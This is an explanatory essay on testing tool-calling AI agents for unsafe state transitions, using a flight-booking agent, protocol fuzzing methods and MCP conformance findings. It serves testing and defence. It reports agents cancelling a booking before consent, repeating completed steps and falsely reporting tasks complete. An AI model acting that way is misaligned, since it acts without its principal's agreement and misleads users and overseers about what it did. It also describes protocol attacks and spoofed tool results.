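# Testing multi-turn, tool-calling AI agents for unexpected or unsafe state transitions

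## What is a state transition in an AI agent that calls tools?

An AI agent is a language model together with the prompts, tools and ordinary software that let it act over several steps, such as editing code, processing a loan application or cancelling an airline booking. Its tools are functions such as a database query or a shell command. The software around the model, called the runtime, keeps the conversation, runs the tools the model calls and enforces permissions. The state of the agent and the systems it touches at a given moment includes whether the customer has said yes, whether the reservation is active or cancelled, and whether a tool call is still pending. A state transition is a change from one state to another. A message, a tool call or a tool result can cause one.

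Transitions are hard to test because whether a tool call is correct can depend on when the agent makes it. For example, an agent should cancel a customer's flight only after the customer agrees, but the call looks the same if the agent makes it one message too early. Software testers look for faults like this with two older methods, protocol fuzzing and model-based testing, which involve sending messages in the wrong order, making components fail and comparing a system's behaviour with a model of its states.

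### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. Other agents that call tools follow much the same loop:

1. The user sends a message. The runtime adds it to a list that already holds the instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the earlier conversation.
2. The runtime sends the list to the model. The model produces either a reply for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
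3. If the output is a tool call, the runtime executes it and appends the call and its result to the list.
4. The runtime sends the longer list back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a reply instead of a call.

One turn is everything from the user's message to that reply, and Bolin says it could contain hundreds of tool calls. A run's trace is the ordered record of its messages, calls, results and state changes. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) call this the trajectory in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* and note that many agent failures are visible only there.

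Codex resends the whole conversation history with every request, so the model can access earlier events only through what the runtime sends. The reply is also only part of the output. If the agent ends its turn with a message that a file is ready, a tester who reads only the replies never checks the file on disk, which is what the user wanted.

### Four places where state lives

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a simulated customer-service benchmark, defines the state as the databases and the history of the interaction. Its transition function takes a state and an action and returns a new state and an observation. The action can come from the agent or the simulated customer. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode, so the state can change without the agent acting.

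For testing, it helps to distinguish two more places where state is held. The runtime records which permissions are in force, which calls are pending and, when several agents share a conversation, which one is active. Some agents also have a persistent memory, which keeps notes from one conversation to the next. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes a scenario in which an agent's memories are about drivers who used the emergency lane in exceptional cases. The agent then recommends that lane in ordinary slow traffic, and nothing in the current conversation would explain that advice.

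These places can disagree, for example when a booking agent calls the airline's cancel function and the database cancels the reservation, but the network then loses the response.

| Place | What it holds | After the lost answer |
|---|---|---|
| Message history | Messages, tool calls and results that the model will receive next | A timeout error |
| Runtime | Permissions, pending calls, active agent | A call with the status "failed" |
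| Outside systems | Databases, files, accounts | A cancelled reservation |
| Persistent memory | Notes from earlier conversations | A note that the customer flies on Friday |

The model's next output depends on the history, so the agent may well tell the customer that the cancellation failed, or try again. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that could run shell commands. Several agents reported a task as complete when the state of the underlying system showed that it was not.

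Bolin explains that when a Codex user changes the approval mode mid-conversation, the runtime appends a message to tell the model. The permission is then recorded in both the actual setting and the message, and a bug in the runtime could make them disagree. Codex also replaces a long history with a shorter summary once it passes a size limit. This changes the agent's state without a user message or a change in any outside system, and a summary that omitted a customer's refusal would change what the agent does next.

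An agent can also take a wrong step when its record of the task is accurate. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents a procurement plan in which each step was to happen once. In one run, the user mentioned a finished step again, with a new work-order number but no instruction to redo it. A checklist in the prompt marked the step as done. The agent acknowledged this in its reply but still booked the step a second time.

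### A booking agent in four states

The running example is a booking agent that takes its rules from the airline policy of *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench. The policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before any action that updates the booking database. Its examples of such actions don't include cancelling, so the running example explicitly requires confirmation for cancelling too. The cancellation rules, which *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reprints, require the agent to get the user id, the reservation id and the reason. They also limit which reservations qualify and warn that the booking system does not check this. The function names below match the list in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026).

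The labels START, IDENTIFIED, CONFIRMATION REQUESTED and CANCELLED are enough to describe the agent's progress. Each is an abstract state, a label that groups concrete situations a tester chooses to treat as the same. IDENTIFIED, for example, applies regardless of who the customer is, which reservation they have or how they phrase the request. A guard is a condition that must hold before a transition may happen.

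| From | Event | Guard | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | The agent looks up the customer and the reservation | The reservation belongs to the customer | IDENTIFIED |
| IDENTIFIED | The agent states what it will cancel and asks for a yes | The agent has the reason for cancelling | CONFIRMATION REQUESTED |
| CONFIRMATION REQUESTED | The customer declines | None | IDENTIFIED |
| CONFIRMATION REQUESTED | The agent calls `cancel_reservation` | The customer has said yes to this cancellation | CANCELLED |

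In a correct run, the customer gives her user id and reservation number and says her plans have changed. The agent calls `get_user_details` and `get_reservation_details`, then ends the first turn by replying with the flight and the terms and asking whether to go ahead. The customer agrees. In the second turn, the agent calls `cancel_reservation`, receives a success message and tells her the cancellation succeeded.

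In the unsafe run, the same customer gives the same details but asks what she would get back if she cancelled. The agent makes the two lookups, calls `cancel_reservation` with the right reservation number, receives a success message, and only then asks whether she would like to go ahead. She says yes. Both runs make the same three calls in the same order, with the same arguments and no errors, so their tool logs are identical, and so are their final databases. The only difference is whether she says yes before or after the last call, which a tester can see only in a trace that interleaves the messages and tool calls.

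This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 523 risky agent runs in which the risk arose under benign conditions.

A checker that looks at one action at a time can miss most policy violations that depend on earlier steps. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 office workflows that end in a policy violation, each paired with a harmless workflow that ends in the same action. A checker that received only the last action flagged 9% of the violations. A checker that also received the earlier steps, and reconstructed facts such as approvals and data sensitivity from them, flagged 96%. Much of that gap follows from the design, because the benchmark includes only cases in which no single action reveals the violation. The paper's four-week audit of a marketing agent in commercial use is more informative about ordinary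 work, and the gap there was still 49 percentage points. However, the audit covered only one agent, and that agent's problems inspired the benchmark.

A rule-based guardrail that read the earlier steps without working out the state still left 92% of the state-dependent violations in place. This is a practical reason to use abstract states, since a long trace becomes useful once somebody has decided which facts in it matter.

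It also matters where the guard sits. In τ-bench it is a sentence in the prompt, and the model has to obey it. Zhang and colleagues compared several arrangements on their procurement tasks with a 235-billion-parameter model that did not reason before each turn:

| How the task state reaches the agent | Share of episodes fully correct |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.38 |
| Accurate checklist in the prompt | 0.55 |
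| Direct instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 0.84 |
| Runtime refuses actions that break the state rules | 0.98 |

The last figure is high partly because a gate that refuses every forbidden booking rules out most of the possible errors. Reasoning before each turn narrowed the differences. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, a similar gate raised the large model's success rate from 0.39 to 0.54 but made no difference for a smaller model that already rarely broke the policy.

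### Unexpected is not the same as unsafe

A transition is unexpected if the tester's model does not contain it, and unsafe if it breaks a requirement. The jump from IDENTIFIED to CANCELLED is both, so the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose the agent has just asked a customer for confirmation, and the customer raises a claim for a damaged suitcase. The agent has no tool for claims, so it calls `transfer_to_human_agents`. This transition is unexpected because the four-state model doesn't include it, but the policy requires it for requests the agent can't handle. The model therefore needs another state.

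Suppose a customer says yes to cancelling a ticket that does not meet the airline's conditions for cancellation. The agent goes from CONFIRMATION REQUESTED to CANCELLED, as the table above permits, and the function succeeds because it performs no checks. The transition is expected but unsafe, because the tester's guard required consent but not eligibility. This problem is more likely in models that a tester infers from recorded runs. If the agent habitually skipped the confirmation in those runs, the inferred model includes the skip as expected behaviour.

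An oracle is the rule or procedure that decides whether a test run was correct. Comparing a run with the model works as an oracle only for unexpected transitions. To judge safety, a tester needs the safety requirements, preferably in a form that a program can check. Coverage is the share of a stated set of test targets that a test suite has exercised, and it doesn't establish safety either. A suite that triggers all four transitions in the booking table has covered 100% of them, but it may never have tried an unsafe transition that isn't in the table. Huo and colleagues report that no widely accepted standard yet exists for how much testing an agent needs.

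An agent can also err by failing to make a transition. Zhang and colleagues sort errors into six kinds: executing a step too early, repeating a finished step, executing a cancelled step, executing a step nobody requested, omitting a step that was due, and refusing to repeat a step when the user had authorised the repeat. Omissions and wrongful refusals leave no forbidden transition in the trace, so a tester who scans only for forbidden transitions will miss them.

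### State-induced risk amplification

An unsafe transition can also change how the agent behaves afterwards. The usual formal model for this is the Markov decision process. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ that weighs later rewards against immediate ones. P is the important part for safety. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) adopts the framework because an agent's next safety state depends on both its current state and the action it chooses. The policy π(a | s) describes the agent's own tendencies as the probability that it chooses action a in state s.

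*State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a paper at a NeurIPS workshop on multi-turn interaction, uses this framework to state a hypothesis with two links. The agent's actions can move the system into a risky state, and being in that state can make further risky actions more likely. If R is the set of risky states, U the set of risky actions, a an action the agent takes and b a harmless alternative, the links look roughly like this:

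- P(s′ ∈ R | s, a) > P(s′ ∈ R | s, b)
- π(U | s ∈ R) > π(U | s ∉ R)

The upper line is about the environment and the lower one about the agent. Amplification needs both.

In an invented example, an agent takes a risky action at 2% of steps until the first such action puts it in a lasting risky state, where the rate is 20%. Over 10 steps it takes 0.35 risky actions on average, against 0.20 if the rate had stayed at 2%. Over 50 steps the averages are 4.3 and 1.0. The chance of at least one risky action is the same either way, so a test that stops at the first failure cannot detect amplification, and short tests will show little of it.

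The workshop paper tested the hypothesis in an experimental setup inspired by traffic monitoring and found that the amplification does occur in practice. This is evidence that the effect exists, but a single setup in one domain is not enough to estimate how often it occurs in booking or coding agents, or to assume that every risky state has it.

The closest broader evidence comes from *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), which ran Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment on 40 office and technical tasks, collected 357 traces, and gave each step one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and code debugging, the chance stayed below 5% from every level. If risky states do make further risk more likely, the size of the effect probably depends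 heavily on the task.

But these figures don't isolate amplification. All 100 research and communication traces ended in a violation, so a high probability from the mild level may reflect the task more than the state. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all the tasks, a violation within five steps was more likely from the mild level (46%) than from the critical one (30%), largely because mild states came disproportionately from the communication tasks. Some of the violations may also have been harmless emails, because the classifier worked from the tools in use and could not check whether an email's text was free of private data. A statistical test also rejected the assumption that the current risk level alone determines the odds of the next one, so the five labels evidently leave out some relevant history.

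A cleaner test would hold the task fixed and vary the prefix, the sequence of steps that brings the agent to the state under test. One prefix would leave the booking agent at IDENTIFIED after an ordinary lookup, and the other would leave it there after it had cancelled a different reservation without asking. The tester would then send the same next message after each prefix, many times because model outputs vary, and count how often the agent skips the confirmation in each case.

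## How does protocol fuzzing test a system that has states?

Testers of network software have long brought a system to a chosen state, sent it one more message and checked what it did. A network protocol sets which messages two programs may exchange and in what order. For example, a file server should refuse to create a directory for a client that hasn't logged in. Fuzzing is automated testing with many generated or mutated inputs, often chosen using the results of earlier ones. In protocol fuzzing, those inputs are the messages that programs exchange.

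### The booking agent as a finite state machine

A finite state machine is the usual way to describe such a system exactly. It consists of:

- a finite set of states S, including a start state s₀
- a finite set of inputs I and a finite set of outputs O
- a transition function δ(s, i), which gives the next state after input i in state s
- an output function λ(s, i), which gives the response to that input

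Both functions need a value for every pair of state and input, including pairs nobody expects. This makes the machine useful for testing, because specifications tend to describe only the expected order of inputs.

For the booking agent, the inputs are the customer's messages, since a tester can send those, and the outputs are the agent's tool calls and replies. Four kinds of message are enough here. The customer can identify herself and her reservation, ask to cancel it (giving a reason), confirm, or withdraw the request. All four refer to the same reservation.

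Four states and four inputs make 16 pairs. The specification describes the four in italics below. The other 12 are out-of-sequence inputs, valid messages that arrive in a state where the agent doesn't expect them. The responses in those 12 cells are proposals, and a tester would have to agree on them with the airline.

| State | Identify | Ask to cancel | Confirm | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
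| START | *Look up the reservation, go to IDENTIFIED* | Ask for the user id and reservation number | Say there is nothing to confirm | Say there is no request to withdraw |
| IDENTIFIED | Say it already has these details | *State what it will cancel and ask for a yes, go to CONFIRMATION REQUESTED* | Ask what the customer is agreeing to | Say the booking is unchanged |
| CONFIRMATION REQUESTED | Repeat the question | Repeat the question | *Cancel the reservation, go to CANCELLED* | *Leave the booking alone, go to IDENTIFIED* |
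| CANCELLED | Say the reservation is already cancelled | Say the same, without a second cancel call | Say the same, without a second cancel call | Say it has already cancelled and can't undo it |

In all 12 proposed cells, the agent stays in its current state and changes nothing in the database. Any update to a booking during one of these tests is therefore a fault, which the tester can check easily, but the wording of the reply is harder to judge.

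Some cells are debatable. A customer who answers the confirmation question with "just cancel it" has arguably said yes, so the tester has to decide in advance whether that message counts as confirming or as repeating the request.

### Conformance testing

Conformance testing checks whether a real system behaves like a given machine. To test one pair, the tester:

1. resets the system to its start state
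2. sends a prefix that should lead to the state under test
3. sends the input and compares the response with λ(s, i)
4. checks that the system is now in the state δ(s, i)

For example, to test a second confirmation after a cancellation, the tester first sends a prefix of messages that identify the user, ask to cancel, and confirm. The tester then confirms again and checks that the agent doesn't call `cancel_reservation` a second time.

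Step 4 is difficult when the tester can't see the state directly. Suppose a customer withdraws her request to cancel a flight, and the agent replies that it has left the booking alone but still treats the confirmation question as open. The reply is correct, so the fault only shows up later, when the customer says "yes" to something else and the agent cancels her flight.

Chow's W-method, published in 1978, identifies the state by sending further inputs. The tester chooses a set W of input sequences such that any two states respond differently to at least one of them. For the booking agent, W can contain two messages, "Ask to cancel" and "Confirm". "Ask to cancel" gets a different response in every state except IDENTIFIED and CONFIRMATION REQUESTED, where the agent asks the same confirmation question. "Confirm" separates those two, because it should lead to a cancellation only in CONFIRMATION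 REQUESTED. The tester must send each message in a separate run from the start, since sending it may change the state.

The complete set of tests is

P · (I⁰ ∪ I¹ ∪ … ∪ Iᵏ) · W

where P contains the empty sequence and every prefix followed by every input, Iʲ is the set of all input sequences of length j, and k is the number of extra states the tester thinks the real system might have. For the booking agent, P has 17 members, so k = 0 gives 17 × 2 = 34 sequences. Allowing one extra state gives 170 and allowing two gives 714, before removing duplicates.

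Passing all these tests proves that the system matches the machine if the system always responds the same way to the same sequence of inputs and has no more states than the tester allowed for. A system with more states may pass every test and still have a wrong transition.

### Invalid content and invalid order

Input can be wrong in its content or in its order. *Protocol state machines and session languages*, by Poll, de Ruiter and Schubert, accordingly distinguishes a language of valid messages from a language of valid sessions. A reservation number with letters in place of digits is an invalid message. If a user says "yes" before the agent has asked anything, the error is in the order, and checking that message alone can't detect it. The same distinction applies to the protocols that connect agents to their tools, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

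*EVSEFuzz* (Gumaste, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer for electric-vehicle charging systems that has separate components for content faults and order faults. One component distorts the content, for example by putting 5,000 bytes in a field that allows 20. The other sends a stored prefix, such as the login messages, and then a message that doesn't belong at that point. The four crashes listed in the paper all came from malformed or oversized content. This doesn't show that order faults are rare, because they often cause no crash, and the fuzzer relies on error responses and lost connections to detect faults.

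### What these methods found in TLS

TLS is the protocol that secures most web connections. Each connection starts with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on encryption keys and the server usually proves its identity. A program that accepts handshake messages in the wrong order may skip that proof.

de Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, had no model of each program to test against, so they learned one. Their software sent sequences of TLS messages, built a hypothetical state machine from the responses, and then used a version of the W-method to look for a sequence that contradicted it. Each contradiction led to a better hypothesis. De Ruiter and Poll then inspected the finished machines by hand for superfluous states and for unexpected routes to a successful exchange of data.

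"Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations" examined nine implementations and found new security flaws in three: GnuTLS, OpenSSL and Java's Secure Socket Extension. The state machine for one version of GnuTLS had 12 states, compared with 7 after the developers fixed it. Most of the extra states formed a shadow path through the handshake. A client entered this path by sending a heartbeat request, which normally keeps an open connection alive, before the handshake had finished. The server appeared to carry on as usual but failed at the last handshake message. GnuTLS kept the handshake messages in a buffer to compute a checksum over them at the end, and the heartbeat had emptied the buffer. Every message in the sequence was valid, and the error appeared only some messages after the heartbeat that caused it.

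*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) explains how such faults can arise when a program supports several variants of a protocol. Suppose one variant uses message A followed by B, and another uses C followed by D. A programmer who merges them may write a client that accepts A or C, followed by B or D. The client then also accepts A followed by D, a handshake that neither variant allows, and the code for D may rely on data that only C provides.

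A TLS implementation that receives a message out of sequence should usually respond with an `unexpected_message` alert. Many of the implementations that Beurdouche and colleagues tested carried on instead. Some of these flaws were harmless, but others let an attacker on the network impersonate a server. In the attack they called SKIP, the attacker left out handshake messages. In FREAK, the attacker exploited a deliberately weak type of key designed to comply with old US export rules. Their reports led to security updates in many major browsers, servers and TLS libraries.

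A booking agent that can both rebook and cancel has a similar problem. Both actions require the customer's agreement, and if the agent tracks only whether she has agreed, her yes to a new flight could authorize a cancellation. The guard in the booking example therefore requires a yes to the specific cancellation.

A later version of *A Messy State of the Union* points out that a TLS program whose state machine is too strict may fail to work with other programs. A test suite for an agent therefore needs to include both the four specified pairs and the 12 out-of-sequence ones. Otherwise, an agent that never cancels anything would pass.

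### How AFLNet searches for new states

Writing a detailed model by hand takes work, and the result may not match the program. Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2020), in *AFLNET*, start from recorded traffic instead. AFLNet acts as the client and repeats the following loop:

1. It picks a state to focus on, favouring states that it has rarely exercised or that led to discoveries before.
2. It picks a recorded message sequence that reaches that state and splits it into a prefix, a middle part and an ending.
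3. It sends the prefix unchanged, so that the server reaches the chosen state.
4. It mutates the middle part by inserting, deleting, duplicating or replacing messages, or by changing individual bytes.
5. It replays the original ending, because the effect of a mutation may show up only in later responses.
6. It reads the state from the response codes. If the sequence reached a new state, a new transition or new code in the server, AFLNet keeps it as a starting point for further mutations.

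Pham and colleagues illustrate this with FTP, a protocol for transferring files. In the recording, a client sends its user name, gets code 331 (password required), sends the correct password, gets code 230 (logged in), and creates a directory. AFLNet keeps the user name and changes the password. The server responds with 530 (not logged in), which wasn't in the recording. AFLNet then replays the rest, and the server rejects the request to create a directory with the same code. AFLNet keeps this sequence because it revealed a new state.

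This search found a hidden transition in Live555, a video-streaming server. A client should send a setup request and then a separate play request, but a setup request with one extra parameter moved the server straight to playing. The code included the comment "this isn't legal, but some clients do this". The shortcut was harmless by itself, but an attacker could follow it with an oversized message and read a few bytes of memory that the server had already released. AFLNet found the flaw in 1 hour 38 minutes on average. A fuzzer that followed a handwritten model of the protocol did not find it in 24 hours, because the transition wasn't in the standard and so wasn't in the model. A simpler fuzzer that tracked code coverage but not states also missed it.

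A larger evaluation found less benefit from state information. In *AFLNet Five Years Later*, Meng, Pham and colleagues (2024) compared AFLNet using code and state feedback with AFLNet using only code feedback, on 12 servers with ten 24-hour runs each. State feedback left code coverage almost unchanged (+0.01%) but increased the average number of observed state transitions roughly 36-fold. Two servers account for most of that increase, and the median increase was about 80%. Meng and colleagues suggest that response codes may be a poor definition of state for some servers.

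Meng and colleagues also compared state feedback without code feedback against blind mutation. This comparison is more relevant to agents, because a tester usually can't see which parts of a language model an input exercised. State feedback alone did significantly better than blind mutation on six of the 12 servers, but it helped little on servers that showed only a few states. This suggests that abstract states can guide a search when no other feedback is available, provided that they distinguish enough situations.

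### Keeping a sequence valid

Mutating a recording easily breaks it, because later messages often depend on values from earlier ones. A recorded request to delete reservation 501 fails if the server gave the new reservation a different number this time.

RESTler, a fuzzer for web APIs from Microsoft Research, works out which calls produce the data that other calls need. If one call creates a reservation and returns its number, and another deletes a reservation by number, RESTler tries the creation first and passes the number to the deletion call. It builds longer sequences by adding calls whose inputs are already available, and it uses the server's responses to drop sequences that don't work.

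However, this order concerns data, not permission. The function `cancel_reservation` needs a reservation number, which the customer provides at the start, before she agrees to cancel. An unsafe run in which the agent cancels first and asks afterwards therefore still satisfies this order.

*Language-Based Protocol Testing* (Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller, 2025) describes a fuzzer that uses a grammar covering both sides of the conversation. Each rule records who sends a message and what may follow it. Constraints link values across messages, for example by requiring an email server to repeat the host name that the client gave. The fuzzer uses the same constraints to generate valid messages and to check the responses. For a booking agent, a similar constraint could require the reservation number in the cancel call to match the one in the confirmation question.

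Somebody has to write such a specification. *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) uses a language model to draft a simpler kind of model, a program that generates random message sequences, and to revise it based on the server's behaviour. The paper reports 12 potential bugs in three protocol implementations. Someone testing an agent might instead derive such a model from recorded conversations.

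*InterceptFuzz* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2026) concentrates on protecting the prefix. The tool stores recorded packet sequences in a tree, replays the exact path to a chosen point and then delivers a mutated packet. It found seven previously unknown kinds of crash in OpenThread, software for wireless home and sensor networks. A much simpler method, which mutated the whole sequence as one input, found the same seven, although some of them appeared in fewer of its runs. Protecting the prefix seems to help the search, since it improved code coverage on two of the three targets, but the crash results alone are weak evidence for this.

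### The assumptions an agent breaks

These methods work best on a system with a finite set of inputs, a readable state label, repeatable responses and quick resets. Many network servers come close to meeting these conditions, but an agent meets none of them.

De Ruiter and Poll tested TLS servers with eight kinds of message, but a customer can confirm a cancellation in any number of ways, and some of them, such as "fine, as long as I get my money back", are only partly a yes. Each of the four inputs in the booking table is therefore a group of messages, and the agent may treat two messages in the same group differently. One message can also contain two inputs, as when a customer identifies herself and asks to cancel in the same sentence.

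*StateAFL* (2021) describes some ordinary protocols whose responses have no status code to identify the state, so AFLNet's developers had to construct one from other fields. Other fuzzers get the state from inside the program. In *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic* (2026), Yin, Chen and colleagues had language models read the source code of a chess program and choose which variables to log as its state. Their fuzzer reached over 900 times as many distinct board positions as a standard one in two hours, although they tried it on only one program.

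A tester could log an agent's runtime and tools in the same way. The reservation's status is easy to read from the database, but there may be no variable that records whether the customer has agreed to cancel, unless the developer adds one. Relying on the agent's reply for this isn't safe, because the reply can be wrong.

Repeatability matters most for the prefix. Meng and colleagues explicitly assume that the same message sequence always produces the same transitions. Siroš and colleagues assume this too, and ensure it by running their simulators with a fixed random seed. An agent's outputs vary, so the same messages may leave it at IDENTIFIED in one run and at CONFIRMATION REQUESTED in the next. If each message had a 95% chance of leading to the intended state, a prefix of ten messages would get there in only about 60% of runs. The W-method's guarantee would no longer hold either, because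 one correct response doesn't show that the next will be correct. A search like AFLNet's would also waste effort, since an old sequence can produce a new transition by chance.

An agent is hard to reset because so much of its state lies outside the conversation. AFLNet restarts the server after every message sequence, but someone testing the booking agent must also restore the database and clear any persistent memory. They can't take back an email the agent has sent, so most such tests need simulated tools.

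Learning an agent's state machine this way could also be slow. For GnuTLS, learning a 12-state machine took about 7,000 message sequences in 45 minutes, or less than half a second each. If a conversation with an agent takes a minute, 7,000 of them would take almost five days when run one after another. De Ruiter and Poll also saved a lot of work by never extending a sequence after the server had closed the connection. An agent usually continues the conversation after an unexpected message, so testers can rarely take this shortcut.

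## Do agents' tool protocols reject messages that are invalid or out of sequence?

Ordinary program code connects an agent's runtime to its tools, and it varies less than the model does. The same opening messages usually lead to the same state, so protocol fuzzing applies more directly here than anywhere else in an agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely adopted standard for this connection. Published tests suggest that its official libraries enforce the basic order of a session but accept many malformed values and fail to enforce a few rules that depend on earlier messages. Most of those tests assume sessions, which a new version of MCP removed in July 2026.

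### An MCP session

MCP dates from November 2024. The runtime contains one client for each tool server, which may be a local program or a remote service. The client and server exchange three kinds of messages. A request has an identifier and a method name. A response repeats the request's identifier and carries a result or an error. A notification has no identifier and gets no response.

Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), which belong to the revision dated 2025-11-25, a typical session goes like this:

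1. The client sends an `initialize` request with its protocol version and its capabilities, meaning the optional features it supports. One of these is elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question.
2. The server responds with its own version and capabilities. From then on, both sides may use only the capabilities they have negotiated.
3. The client sends an `initialized` notification to signal that it is ready.
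4. The client requests `tools/list`, and the server returns its tools with their descriptions and the arguments they take.
5. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result.

The lifecycle rules fix the order of only the first three steps. For the booking agent, `cancel_reservation` would appear in the list at step 4, and the request to cancel a reservation would come at step 5.

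### The July 2026 revision removed the session

The current MCP revision, 2026-07-28, has no handshake and no protocol session. It was still current in mid-November 2026, when Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced a target date of 30 March 2027 for the next revision in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server that needs to remember something between calls returns a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an argument in later calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement explains that any request can now go to any copy of a server, which makes large deployments easier to run.

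A `tools/call` as the first message broke the old rules but is normal under the new ones, so a tester must know which revision a server follows before judging its response. The old rules also required a server to remember which capabilities the client had declared, while the new rules forbid it from relying on earlier requests for this information. To test a server under the new rules, a tester can declare support for elicitation in one request, omit it from the next, and check that the server doesn't try to question the user during the second.

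A May 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol also allows a server to support both styles. Beurdouche and colleagues traced several TLS flaws to programs that merged variants of a protocol, so I think these servers need tests that mix the two styles, such as an old handshake followed by a new-style request with different capabilities.

### Five messages to send at the wrong moment

The middle column below follows the lifecycle and message rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2025). The right-hand column follows the protocol's November 2026 working draft, which could still change before the next release.

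| Test | Revision 2025-11-25 | After the session's removal |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call before initialization | The client should not send it, but the lifecycle rules give no server reaction | There is no initialization. The server must reject a request without a version or capabilities, with error -32602 |
| A response with an unknown identifier | The sender must copy the request's identifier. No receiver reaction given | The same |
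| A second response to one request | No receiver reaction given | The same |
| A request that needs a capability the client never declared | Neither side may use it, but the lifecycle rules give no error code | The server must return error -32021 and list the missing capabilities |
| A result for a call the client never made | As for an unknown identifier | The same |

The rules for responses apply to the sender and don't specify how the receiver should react to a stray one. A tester therefore has to decide what behavior counts as correct, as with the 12 proposed cells in the booking table. It is reasonable to expect the client to discard the stray response, keep waiting for the real one and pass nothing to the model. If the runtime instead appended a stray "reservation cancelled" to the message history, the agent would probably tell the customer about a cancellation that never happened.

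In a harder variant of the last test, the server uses the identifier of another pending request. For example, the client might call `get_reservation_details` and the server might answer with a success message for a cancellation. The identifier matches, and the general message rules let a result have any structure, so only a check specific to that tool would catch the mix-up.

Duplicate responses need more care under the new draft, which forbids a client from reusing an identifier only while the earlier request is unanswered. The old revision forbade reuse for the whole session. A client may now send a request with identifier 5, receive the response and use 5 again. If a duplicate of the first response then arrives on a connection that carries all responses in one stream, its identifier matches the new request. A tester should send the duplicate both immediately and after the client has reused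 the identifier.

The new revision also needs a test that the old one didn't. Over HTTP, a request now repeats its method and tool name in the headers so that a gateway can authorize it without reading the body. Such a gateway could authorize a request whose header names a harmless lookup but whose body names `cancel_reservation`. The server should reject the mismatch with error -32020, as Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* explains.

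### Why a valid message can be illegal in its session

A schema specifies which fields a single message must have, their types and their allowed values. It can't express a rule that depends on earlier messages. For example, if a client declares that it can show the user a form but can't open a web address, a well-formed request from the server to open one passes the schema but is illegal in that session. Poll and colleagues make the same distinction between valid messages and valid sessions.

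Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*, turn this into a definition. Let C_s be the structural constraints in MCP's schema, C_b the behavioural constraints in its written rules, and V_I the constraints that an implementation I enforces. The conformance gap is then

Gap(I) = (C_s \ V_I) ∪ (C_b \ V_I)

where the backslash means "without". The gap is everything that MCP requires and the implementation doesn't enforce.

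### What MCPGuard found

MCPGuard examines the official MCP software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that many developers use to build clients and servers. If an SDK omits a check, every program built on it also lacks that check unless the developer adds it. The tool looks for these omissions in two ways.

The structural track compares the schema with the SDK's description of each message, field by field. For example, the schema limits `costPriority` to numbers between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK required only a number. MCPGuard therefore sent 1001.0, and the SDK accepted it.

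MCPGuard's behavioural track collects sentences from the written rules that contain keywords such as MUST, finds SDK functions that seem related to each rule, and gives a language model up to 4,000 characters of that code. The model judges three times whether a required check is missing, and the majority decides. In one case, the code checked that the client supported elicitation but not that it supported the kind the server wanted to use.

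Both tracks produce only candidates, and MCPGuard then tries to confirm each one by giving the SDK an invalid value, or by reading more of the source code and, where possible, running a real session that breaks the rule. This step removed 17 of 44 structural candidates and 34 of 39 behavioural ones. One of the removed candidates was the first test in the table above. The one function that the language model read had no check for a request before initialization, but in a live session an outer layer of the SDK rejected the request with error -32602.

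The confirmed findings, for Python SDK 1.26.0 and TypeScript SDK 1.29.0, were:

| Missing check | Track | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of web addresses and similar identifiers | Structural | 5 | 14 |
| Encoding of binary data | Structural | 2 | 0 |
| Numeric range | Structural | 3 | 0 |
| Required field | Structural | 1 | 2 |
| Check before a protocol action | Behavioural | 1 | 1 |
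| Negotiated capability | Behavioural | 1 | 1 |
| Authorization rule | Behavioural | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 13 | 19 |

Only five of the 32 findings are behavioural, and they concern three rules, two of which have findings in both SDKs. I wouldn't conclude from this that order faults are rare, because MCPGuard could link only about 70% of the 485 written rules to any code and didn't assess the rest. It also checks one rule at a time and, unlike the TLS tests, doesn't search through sequences of messages.

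Both SDKs had passed all 42 applicable checks in the official MCP test suite, and a second suite, from Yaw Labs, had reported no failures of required checks. Neither suite exposed any of the 32 gaps. Both send mostly correct messages to a running server and check the responses. A client built on the same SDK may also block a malformed value before sending it, so MCPGuard used a separate raw client for such tests. Anyone fuzzing an MCP server should probably do the same.

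Some gaps carried over into deployed servers. Sun and colleagues sent malformed web addresses to 32 public servers during the handshake, and all 32 accepted them. They also requested a resource using a malformed identifier. Of the 21 servers that could process this request, 15 rejected it, five tried to look up the resource and one accepted it. Developers had evidently added checks where the server was about to use the value.

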